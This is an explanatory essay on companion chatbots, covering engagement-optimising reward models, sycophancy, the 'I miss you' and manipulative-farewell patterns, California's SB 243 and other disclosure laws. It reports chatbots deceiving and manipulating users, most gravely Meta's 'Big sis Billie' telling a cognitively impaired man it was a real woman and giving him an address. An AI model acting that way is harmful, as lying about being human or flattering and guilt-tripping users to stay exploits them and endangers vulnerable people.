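# Whether disclosure, break reminders and opt-outs restore autonomy to companion chatbot users

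## How companion chatbots hold attention, and what the remedies are meant to repair

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and sustains a relationship over many conversations. People talk to chatbots such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, mostly by text, as they might to a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The character stays the same from one day to the next and keeps some record of what they told it. This definition follows a 2025 California law. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, restates the definition and its exceptions, which are customer-service bots, internal productivity tools, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. An operator is the company or person that makes a companion chatbot available.

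Many operators earn more the longer people stay, and critics argue that some of them manipulate users into talking longer. Lawmakers and companies have responded with three remedies. An AI-status disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI. A break reminder suggests that they pause but does not end the session. An opt-out is a setting or right that lets users turn off a feature or leave the service, and it applies only if they act. California's 2025 law, for instance, requires operators to give users they know to be minors a disclosure and, every three hours, a break reminder. None of these remedies requires operators to change how the companion behaves by default. The dispute is over whether they give users back control of their choices, or leave the manipulation in place and make users responsible for resisting it.

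### Who uses companion chatbots

Replika, launched in 2017, is a fairly typical companion chatbot. Users name the character, design its avatar and choose a relationship type, such as friend or romantic partner. They can hold voice calls with it, and it remembers details from earlier conversations. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. They surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, conducted 30 follow-up interviews, and found that people did not keep to either product's advertised purpose. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back.

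Users can become strongly attached to a companion chatbot even when they have no illusions about what it is. David Adam describes one such case in *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (*Scientific American*, reprinted from *Nature*, May 2025). When an app called Soulmate shut down in 2023, dozens of its users contacted Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, and many described deep grief. They knew the companion was not a person, but they told her that their feelings about the connection were real.

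Survey estimates of companion chatbot use range from 4% to 72%, depending on whom the pollster asks and how. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half (49%) used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Three percent used Character.AI. Among adults under 30, one in five had used a chatbot for emotional support.

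Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that in autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported much higher figures, with 72% of teenagers having used an AI companion at least once and 52% doing so a few times a month or more. The survey's instructions allowed respondents to count using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion, which probably explains much of the gap. A newer survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, covered 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. According to WUWM's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That figure doesn't separate children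 who want a friend from those who are nervous about a test.

The best recent figure from outside the United States comes from Gallup, which found that 33% of respondents aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that Gallup did not select its respondents at random in 14 of those countries, so the figure is a better description of the respondents than of young people worldwide. The two Pew surveys are the safer guide for the United States because their questions cover one use at a time.

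Both the Gallup and the JED researchers found that young people who turn to AI for company or in distress report more loneliness or worse mental health. Neither group could tell whether this use of AI contributes to these problems or results from them. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, ran a trial that gave a companion app to people who had never used one. Before it finished, she told Adam that the early effect on social health was neutral to positive.

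Session length matters for any time-based remedy. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, which Adam also reports, 15% said they logged on daily and more than 90% estimated their sessions at under an hour. American teenagers may not differ much on a typical day. Those who had used AI the day before spent about an hour with it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), though that figure covers AI chatbots of every kind.

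### How operators turn attention into income

Companion apps commonly offer a free basic version and charge for more features. Subscriptions typically cost $10 to $20 a month, according to Scientific American, and give users more control over the companion's looks, traits and voice. Replika has reserved some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users. Operators lose revenue when subscribers leave, so they have a direct interest in bringing people back.

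Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it. In a chatbot, it can affect the wording of each reply. The operator first collects signals of interest from ordinary use, such as session length or return visits. It then trains a model to predict those signals from the text of a conversation. Finally, it uses the predictions to choose among possible replies, or to retrain the chatbot to produce replies predicted to score highly on those signals.

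*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole procedure as Chai Research ran it on its own app. The work is dated, since the chatbot was GPT-J, whose 6 billion parameters are tiny by present standards, but the steps are easy to follow.

The company wanted to raise thirty-day retention, the share of users who come back on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Retention takes a month to measure, so the researchers looked for quicker signs in the chats. They labelled a reply engaging if the user kept writing after it, and not engaging if the user left. They also counted a reply as a failure if the user asked for a different one with the app's "retry" function. Users produced these labels by using the app, so nobody had to rate the replies by hand, and the company gathered 50 million partial conversations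 this way.

On these data the researchers trained a reward model, a smaller language model whose only output is a score. For a candidate reply *r* the score is

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far),

that is, the estimated probability that the reply earns the "engaging" label (*y* = 1) given everything said up to that point. In live use the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored all four, and the app displayed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed as it was. The user saw a single reply and had no sign that three others had lost out to it because they were less likely to keep the conversation going.

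To test the effect, the researchers gave separate groups of new users different versions of the chatbot and followed them for thirty days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
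| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If 100 of every 1,000 new users (an illustrative number) had stayed for a month without the reward model, about 130 would have done so with the best version.

In the table, long conversations and loyal users came from different training targets. Rewarding replies that kept people typing produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention, while rewarding replies that people accepted without a retry doubled that gain and barely lengthened the chats. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a related pattern in Microsoft's Zo, an older chatbot, where the users with the longest sessions later had fewer sessions. This is a correlation and may only reflect different kinds of people. If the pattern holds for current products, a break reminder acts on session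 length, while a subscription business depends more on whether users return.

Irvine and colleagues also found that adding user data lengthened conversations more than enlarging the reward model did. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added about 5. Operators therefore gain more than fees from conversations, because they can use them to make later conversations harder to leave.

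The paper warrants caution because it is a company preprint that still has an "X%" where some results should be. Its abstract also links the rise in retention to a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, but the version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by 16.8%. The paper is good evidence that choosing replies for engagement worked on one app in 2023, but it doesn't show which operators do this today or how well it works with much stronger models.

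### Design choices and by-products

Some of what holds a user's attention is unplanned. After a language model's initial training, developers commonly adjust it using people's judgments of which answers they prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as an inadvertent product of training a model to be helpful. The committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct by the user 49% more often than human answers did. After a single sycophantic exchange, participants were less willing to take responsibility or to repair a quarrel. They also came to trust the flattering system more and to want to use it again. The study concerns AI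 answers in general and does not measure any companion product, though a companion may inherit these tendencies from its underlying model.

Chai's results suggest that a company could increase retention without meaning to. A retry is a sign of disapproval, so a company that trained its chatbot purely to avoid disapproval might have got most of the same gain in retention. Once it saw that gain in its own figures, it would have little commercial reason to remove the cause. The California bill that the committee was analysing seems to have been written with this in mind. Its June 2026 version defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires for the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", so an operator could not escape the definition by showing that it never intended the result.

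Other features look more like deliberate choices. Claire Boine, a law researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, signed up to Replika to see what it was like. She told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded the app, it sent her a message saying that it missed her and asking whether it could send a selfie. The message combines a notification, which draws the user back to the app, with a claim of feeling, which gives her a reason to return. This is one person's experience of one app, but a study by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, suggests that such claims do affect users. She and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021. Many users praised the app for making them feel less alone. Others found it unsettling when the app told them that it was lonely, and some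 felt guilty that they could not give it the attention it seemed to want. Some products apply the same pressure when the user tries to say goodbye, a pattern known as the manipulative farewell.

Memory is harder to judge. A companion that remembers a user's exam or bereavement is more useful than one that starts afresh each evening, and many people choose these products for that continuity. But the stored details also make the product hard to leave, since a rival would have none of them, and the chatbot can use them in personal appeals. Whether memory helps users or is used to manipulate them depends largely on what the operator does with it.

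The evidence is weakest for unpredictable rewards, the mechanism people usually have in mind when they compare apps to gambling. Adam writes that companion apps insert random delays before replies so that the reward arrives irregularly and the user stays hooked, but he offers no measurement. Chai found that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened them by 6%. Those delays were constant rather than random, so the result does not refute Adam, but it is a reason to run an experiment before concluding that slow replies keep users engaged.

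### Autonomy, manipulation and four questions

Autonomy means governing one's choices by reasons and desires one accepts as one's own. Heavy use of a companion chatbot does not by itself show a loss of autonomy. Someone who spends every evening with a companion because she enjoys it, and would say so on reflection, is acting autonomously even if her friends disapprove. She has less autonomy if she meant to sleep at eleven, is still typing at one, and wishes she could stop.

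Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment; philosophers dispute whether it must also be hidden. At eleven at night, a companion chatbot might remind a user that she has an exam in the morning and had asked for help getting to bed on time. This message draws on stored memory and affects what she does, but it gives her a reason she can weigh. If the chatbot instead says that it will be alone and sad all night, nothing about her plans has changed, and the message works, if at all, through guilt.

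Lawyers use the narrower term "dark pattern" for a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. California's statutory definition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, depends on the design's effect but refers to a "user interface", which describes a hidden cancel button better than a sentence in a chat. The attorneys general of 42 states took a broader view when they told several large AI developers in a letter that sycophantic outputs are themselves dark patterns.

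It is easy to agree that a disclosure, a reminder or an exit respects autonomy in general, and much harder to say whether it repairs anything. Four questions help to separate the two. They come from no statute or study and serve here as a common yardstick for the remedies:

- Does the user learn something new?
- Can the user act on it?
- Does the manipulative feature still operate?
- Who bears the cost if the remedy fails?

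Slot machines offer a comparison outside AI. Suppose a regulator required casinos to label every machine with a statement that it keeps, on average, ten cents of each dollar staked. Some players would learn something, because many people have only a vague idea of the odds, but a regular who has watched his money go for years would learn very little. Any player would be free to leave after reading the label, but he may not be able to bring himself to do so in the middle of a losing streak, when he most needs to. The label would not change the feature that keeps him playing, which is the chance that the next pull will pay out. If he read the label and played on, he would still lose his money to the casino, which could now say in its defence that it had warned him.

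The label may still be worth having, since a tourist who reads it and walks away has made a better-informed choice at almost no expense to anyone. But it does most for the people who are least drawn to the machine. A default limit, a restriction that applies unless an authorised person changes it, would work differently. If the machine stopped after an hour, the player would not learn the odds or need to, and the casino would bear part of the cost in lost takings. The limit would also stop a player who was enjoying himself and could afford to continue, so it too can be opposed on grounds of autonomy.

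## California's three-hour reminder: what the 2025 law requires and what was cut from it

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots consists mainly of notices. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides disclosures and break reminders, it requires operators to have a plan for conversations about suicide. SB 243 does not stop operators from training and designing their chatbots to keep people talking. An earlier version would have restricted this, but lawmakers removed that provision six days before the Assembly voted.

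### What operators must do

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) depend on who the user is or what the operator knows. Users in general receive a disclosure that the chatbot is an AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human. An adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion may never see that disclosure, because a reasonable person would already know it was an AI.

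The test is what a reasonable person would believe, regardless of what the particular user believes. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts the case of a Belgian father of two who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person and later took his own life. Under the final act, an operator would owe an adult like him a notice only if a reasonable person would have made the same mistake.

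Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors. They must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, whether or not anyone could mistake the chatbot for a human. For "continuing" interactions, they must also provide "by default" a clear and conspicuous notice at least every three hours that reminds the minor to take a break and repeats that the chatbot is not human. "By default" suggests that someone may switch the reminder off, but the act does not specify who, so an operator might let the child do it. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

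The suitability warning and the suicide protocol apply whatever the user's age. Operators must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. They may not let a chatbot talk to anyone unless they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and publish details of the protocol on their websites. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year.

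Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue. The court can order the operator to comply and award attorney's fees, plus $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, warned that a glitch that delayed a single reminder would expose operators to lawsuits. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary read the clause more narrowly in *Companion Chatbots* (2025), saying that a user could not sue over a missing notice unless it led to tangible harm. On that reading, a family would have to show that their child came to harm because a break reminder was missing. That would be hard to prove, since the child could have dismissed the reminder and carried on.

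### Five hours without a reminder

The act does not define a "continuing" interaction, so who sees the reminder depends on how that word is read. A 15-year-old might talk to a companion chatbot for five hours in six 50-minute sessions, with ten-minute breaks between them. If each session counts as a separate interaction, she never reaches three hours and gets no reminder. A friend who talks for three hours and ten minutes without stopping gets one, despite using the app for nearly two hours less.

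She would also get a reminder under other readings. An operator could add up her use over the day, and the reminder would appear 30 minutes into her fourth session. Or it could count the ten-minute pauses as part of one long interaction, and the reminder would be due just as the fourth session began. Either way, she would get only one, because she would stop before the next was due.

The narrow reading has some support. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the notice was due after every three hours of "continuous engagement". The committee was paraphrasing an earlier text, which said "ongoing", and a court would not have to follow the committee's wording. Until a court decides, an operator that wants to send few reminders can restart the three-hour count whenever a user closes the app, and argue that it has complied.

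On that reading, most users would never see the reminder, given how short the sessions in the MIT Media Lab survey were. The committee cited a figure of about two hours a day for the average Character.AI user, which deserves some caution because it came from a statistics website. Even a user who spent both hours in a single sitting would log off an hour before the reminder was due. The rule covers very long sessions, which may well be the most worrying kind, but misses the user who returns ten times a day. Operators can also train chatbots to encourage return visits, as Chai did.

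### What lawmakers removed

*SB 243* (2025), a page from the Californian news organisation CalMatters, collects the successive versions of the bill with their dates and votes. Four of those versions show how the main provisions changed.

| Provision | 30 January | 28 March | 3 July | 4 September (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | For minors | For all users | For all users | None |
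| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, "periodically" | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors in any case, and every three hours |
| Suggestion to take a break | None | None | None | Known minors, every three hours |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an independent auditor, with a public summary | None |
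| Right to sue | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Until July, most changes made the bill stricter. In March Senator Steve Padilla, its author, extended the engagement clause from minors to all users and set the interval between notices at three hours. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in *Companion chatbots* (2025) that the auditors be independent, and asked what the state would do with the operators' reports. Later amendments required the auditors to be independent and the Office of Suicide Prevention to publish the data.

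The cuts all came on 4 September 2025. Two analyses that Assembly staff wrote for the floor debate show the change. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), on the July text, still lists the engagement clause, notices every three hours for all users, and independent audits. The Legislature's second *Senate Third Reading* (2025), on the September text, lists none of these. All three Assembly committees had finished with the bill by then, so none held a hearing on the final wording. The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 33 to 3 the next day.

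The engagement clause was removed almost without comment. In the September floor analysis, staff told Assembly members about the narrower notices, the loss of the audits and new exemptions for video games and smart speakers, but did not mention the clause. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), prepared for the Senate's final vote, said that the Assembly had significantly narrowed the bill. It did not mention that the clause was gone, and still included a long objection to it.

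The same amendment introduced the break reminder. In every earlier version, the recurring notice said only that the chatbot was not human. The final version also suggests that minors take a break. No analysis presents this as a replacement for the engagement clause, but in practice lawmakers dropped a duty on operators to change what their chatbots do and added a message asking minors to pause their use.

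Lawmakers also made the annual reports less informative. The July version would have required operators to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final version instead requires them to count how often they referred users to a crisis service. A high count could mean that many users were in distress or that the operator was good at noticing distress, and it would not show what the chatbot had been telling users.

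Newsom also preferred notices to stronger restrictions. When he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill about children. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, explains in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) that AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other high-risk behaviour. Newsom objected that this could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". The forum found that six of the seven main chatbot bills of 2025 required disclosure, and that chatbot bills generally did not require audits.

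### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties non-profit, made the main argument against the engagement clause. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the clause was a blanket restriction on speech and would not survive a First Amendment challenge.

The argument depends on how closely a court would examine the clause. If a restriction is content-based, meaning that officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone has broken the law, courts apply strict scrutiny. They presume that the restriction is unconstitutional and uphold it only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means available. EFF doubted that California could meet either condition. It wrote that it was unclear whether chatbot addiction was serious enough to warrant government intervention, and that the clause applied to every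 user, including adults.

EFF was probably right about the level of scrutiny. The clause required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", and an official could hardly judge compliance without reading what the chatbot wrote. The wording was also broad enough to cover harmless messages, such as a Spanish practice companion's suggestion of another lesson tomorrow. The ban on rewards "at unpredictable intervals" was also unclear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave unsolicited "I miss you" messages as an example, but a compliment in the middle of a conversation might also be an unpredictable reward.

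The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the clause, argued that other digital products had long used variable rewards in ways that harmed users' mental health and undermined their informed consent, and that chatbots were "persuasive agents" rather than mere tools. This is an argument about autonomy, but the state would still have to persuade a court that the harm was serious and that a narrower rule would not be enough.

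Lawmakers had narrower options. The January version covered only minors, so they could have addressed EFF's point about adults by returning to it. They could also have regulated the operator's methods instead of the chatbot's words, for example by banning a reward model like Chai's. An inspector could look for such a model without judging any particular message, though a court might still treat the ban as a restriction on speech. No bill analysis includes a reason for removing the clause altogether. Fear of litigation may have played a part, since a court had already blocked California's 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for children by the time the Senate committee met in April.

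Courts apply an easier test to notices. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary cited *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case under which a state may require a business to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest. A statement that a chatbot is not human fits this description well, and the committee expected courts to uphold it, although they might object if it appeared too often. The committee wrote before the break reminder existed, and its reasoning applies less clearly to that reminder because "take a break" is advice, not a fact.

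The annual reports also raised free-speech concerns. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. The committee saw a similar risk in making operators count conversations about suicide, and Padilla was interested in narrowing that duty. This may explain why the final law requires operators to report the number of referrals instead. American constitutional law therefore gives legislators a reason to prefer requiring disclosures to users over restricting what operators do, regardless of which would protect users better.

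### Too much for industry, too little for some supporters

Technology companies thought even the notices went too far. A coalition that included TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called periodic reminders "unnecessary" for general-purpose chatbots, because users were much less likely to mistake them for people. It added that California had required deceptive bots to identify themselves since 2018. That law applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

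The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the coalition had misunderstood the problem. It wrote that the bill was about the harm that can follow from emotional entanglement with a chatbot, and only partly about deception. It mentioned a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. Her case is a good reason to include such products, but it weakens the case for the notice, because someone who already knows she is in love with a chatbot learns nothing from being told again. The engagement clause at least addressed the pressure to become more attached. After lawmakers removed it, the only recurring notice was for minors, and an adult's right to any notice depended on deception, which the committee had said was not its main concern.

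The coalition also objected that notices for minors would force companies to verify users' ages, which would reduce privacy. In July the committee could answer that the bill didn't require age verification, because every user would get the same notices. The September version lost that advantage because its strongest duties depend on whether the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this may depend on what information the operator collects and on another new California law about age checks. An operator that asks for less information may therefore have fewer duties.

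The advocacy group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support for the bill on 7 September. In the letter *SB 243* (2025), its executive director, Haworth, told Padilla that the amendments would give parents and users "a false sense of protection". Haworth complained that the protections were weaker and that operators could easily ignore a rule that depended on actual knowledge of a child's age. Haworth also objected that the exemptions for video games and smart speakers favoured industry, that the independent audits had been removed, and that the public would have to wait until July 2027 for the first reports. The letter did not mention the engagement clause, the only provision that would have required operators to change how their chatbots held users' attention.

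The official list of supporters shrank from eight organisations in July to three in September, but a missing name does not prove a withdrawal, so it is hard to tell how many other supporters left. The Transparency Coalition was not on the September list, yet its co-founder Jai Jaisimha called the law "an important first step" in a statement from Senator Padilla's office. Some positions were also out of date by the final vote. The California State Association of Psychiatrists praised a requirement, no longer in the bill, to report suicidal ideation among minors.

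### New York's notice for every user

New York requires the universal notice that California dropped. Its law on AI companions, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, about eight weeks before California's, according to LexBlog. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. It does not include a suggestion to take a break.

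The difference matters most when the operator does not know the user's age. If the 15-year-old with the six short sessions had signed up as a 30-year-old, a New York operator would still have to give her one notice, at the start of the day. A California operator that believed her might not have to give her any, if the chatbot would not mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. After the first notice, New York's rule has the same weakness as California's, because both depend on the word "continuing".

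New York also enforces its rule differently. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*. The National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions* explains that users cannot bring their own claims under the law. A missing notice is therefore enough for a case in New York, but only if the attorney general chooses to bring one. In California, an injured user can sue without waiting for an official, but must find a lawyer and prove that the violation caused the harm.

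It is unclear whether operators have complied with SB 243 since January 2026 or whether anyone has sued under it. The law will produce little evidence about the reminders because lawmakers removed the audits that would have checked for them, and the annual reports, which begin in July 2027, cover only suicide protocols and crisis referrals. A replacement law, SB 1119, deletes the three-hour reminder that same month.

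## Telling users that the companion is not human

Telling users that the companion is an AI can correct one mistaken belief, that a human is writing the messages. Some users do believe this, and learning otherwise could change what they do. But the Soulmate users who grieved when their app shut down already knew that the companion was software, so their attachment did not depend on a false belief that a notice could have corrected.

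The best evidence that disclosure matters concerns people who would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Most people who open an app sold as an AI companion probably don't believe that. Much of the disagreement over disclosure comes from considering only one of these groups.

### A man who asked whether the chatbot was real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and a transcript of the chat. The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a character Meta created and offered through Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. On the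 evening of 25 March he was hurrying to catch a train to New York when he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

His chat opened with a disclosure that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath the character's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. The conversation was also in the same inbox as his chats with family and friends.

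The chatbot then contradicted the label. It told Wongbandue it had feelings for him that went beyond sisterly love and suggested meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

Wongbandue kept asking whether the chatbot was real because the answer mattered to him, and he decided to make the trip based on what it told him. He did not choose a romance with software. His daughter Julie told Reuters that he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can be certain, since she and her mother both tried to talk him out of the trip and failed. But neither of them knew then that his friend was a chatbot, so they could not tell him the fact that might have stopped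 him.

The case strongly supports making chatbots honest about what they are, but gives little support for adding another notice at the top of the screen. New York's law was not yet in force, but the opening notice it requires would have resembled the one he already had. The whole conversation was about a thousand words long, so he might never have seen the notice repeated at three hours. Under California's "reasonable person" test, a court would have to weigh the small "AI" label against the check mark and the chatbot's own assurances.

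### Forbidding a chatbot to claim that it is human

Horwitz obtained Meta's internal content standards, a document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used when training the company's AI products. It did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates, and Meta's AI characters were still telling users that they were real.

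A rule against claiming to be human would have helped Wongbandue when he asked whether the chatbot was a person, without requiring him to notice or remember a label. The rule would also close a gap that disclosure laws can leave, since an operator could display the required notice and still let its chatbot claim to be human. A regulator could check compliance fairly easily by asking the chatbot many times, in different emotional tones, whether it is a person.

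A useful rule would have to cover statements that imply a human body or a physical place to meet. "Real" is ambiguous, and a chatbot that avoided the word "human" could still mislead someone by giving him an address and a door code. The title of Luria (2025), *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, suggests that some critics see a wider problem than a few false sentences. Horwitz reports that the Rithm Project, a non-profit, has suggested broader guidelines for children's products, which caution against chatbots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or start sexualised conversations.

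Disclosure is difficult to require in fiction, because an adult who writes a detective story with a chatbot may ask the detective whether he is human and want him to say yes. Operators could let a chatbot stay in character until the user sincerely wants to know, but the chatbot would have to judge sincerity from text. If it breaks character unnecessarily, it spoils a scene that the user can resume. Staying in character at the wrong time is far more serious, because a confused user may set out to meet someone who does not exist. That is a good reason to require the honest answer whenever there is doubt, especially when the user talks about meeting.

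Such a rule would still restrict what a chatbot may write, so American operators could raise the free-speech objection that EFF made to California's engagement clause. The objection looks weaker here because giving a false answer to a customer who asks whether he is talking to a human is much closer to ordinary consumer deception than suggesting that he come back tomorrow.

### Europe's duty to disclose, and its exception for obvious cases

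Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The article became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). Unlike the rules in New York and California, it does not require the disclosure to be repeated every three hours.

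The duty to disclose does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances and context. Like California's test, this probably exempts the provider of an app advertised as an AI companion. A provider would find it harder to claim the exception for a character in Messenger, where most other contacts are human.

The exception is awkward because the people most likely to mistake a chatbot for a human are often less observant than the hypothetical person in the Act's test. The Act partly addresses this in a recital, one of its introductory explanatory passages, under which providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, to the extent that the system is meant for them too. Article 50 also doesn't expressly ban chatbots from claiming to be human. One can argue that a chatbot that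 denies being an AI leaves its user uninformed, whatever the opening screen displayed, but this is a matter of interpretation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of notice in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty applied. They recruited 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Both groups used the same chatbot, which had no information about whether its user had seen a label.

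The label made no meaningful difference to support for the policy, which rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without it and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers had decided in advance what size of difference would matter, and their test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also did not make people feel noticeably cooler towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it. Nearly 98% of people shown the label remembered it afterwards, so overlooking it does not explain the result.

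The most likely explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group even remembered seeing a label. Disclosure did have an effect when it gave people new information. Another group that also saw the chatbot's persuasive instructions shifted only about half as much.

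This was a short conversation about politics, so it can't show how a label affects affection that has grown over months. We also learn little from it about the 1–2% of people who did not report talking to an AI, some of whom may have clicked the wrong answer. But on a hypothetical service with ten million users, 1% would be 100,000 people, and a notice might still help them even if it is useless to nearly everyone else.

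### What a label does when people would otherwise assume a human

The result looks different in experiments where some participants believe a human is writing to them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation from their own lives and received a supportive reply written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a human wrote the reply and others that an AI did.

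Participants who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The difference appeared with short and long replies, different delays and several language models. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which companion chatbots sell. Some participants suspected that their supposed human correspondent had used AI, and this suspicion alone lowered their ratings.

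Participants in these studies also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) adds that they were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply, even when an AI reply was available immediately. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar preference. This is a reason for disclosure that does not depend on preventing harm. Many people care whether a human is comforting them and would choose differently if they knew they were talking to an AI, so an operator that conceals this takes that choice away from them.

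AI support can still make people feel heard when it is correctly labelled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises earlier research in which people felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but this advantage disappeared when they believed that an AI had replied. When the researchers labelled both kinds of reply correctly, people felt equally heard by either.

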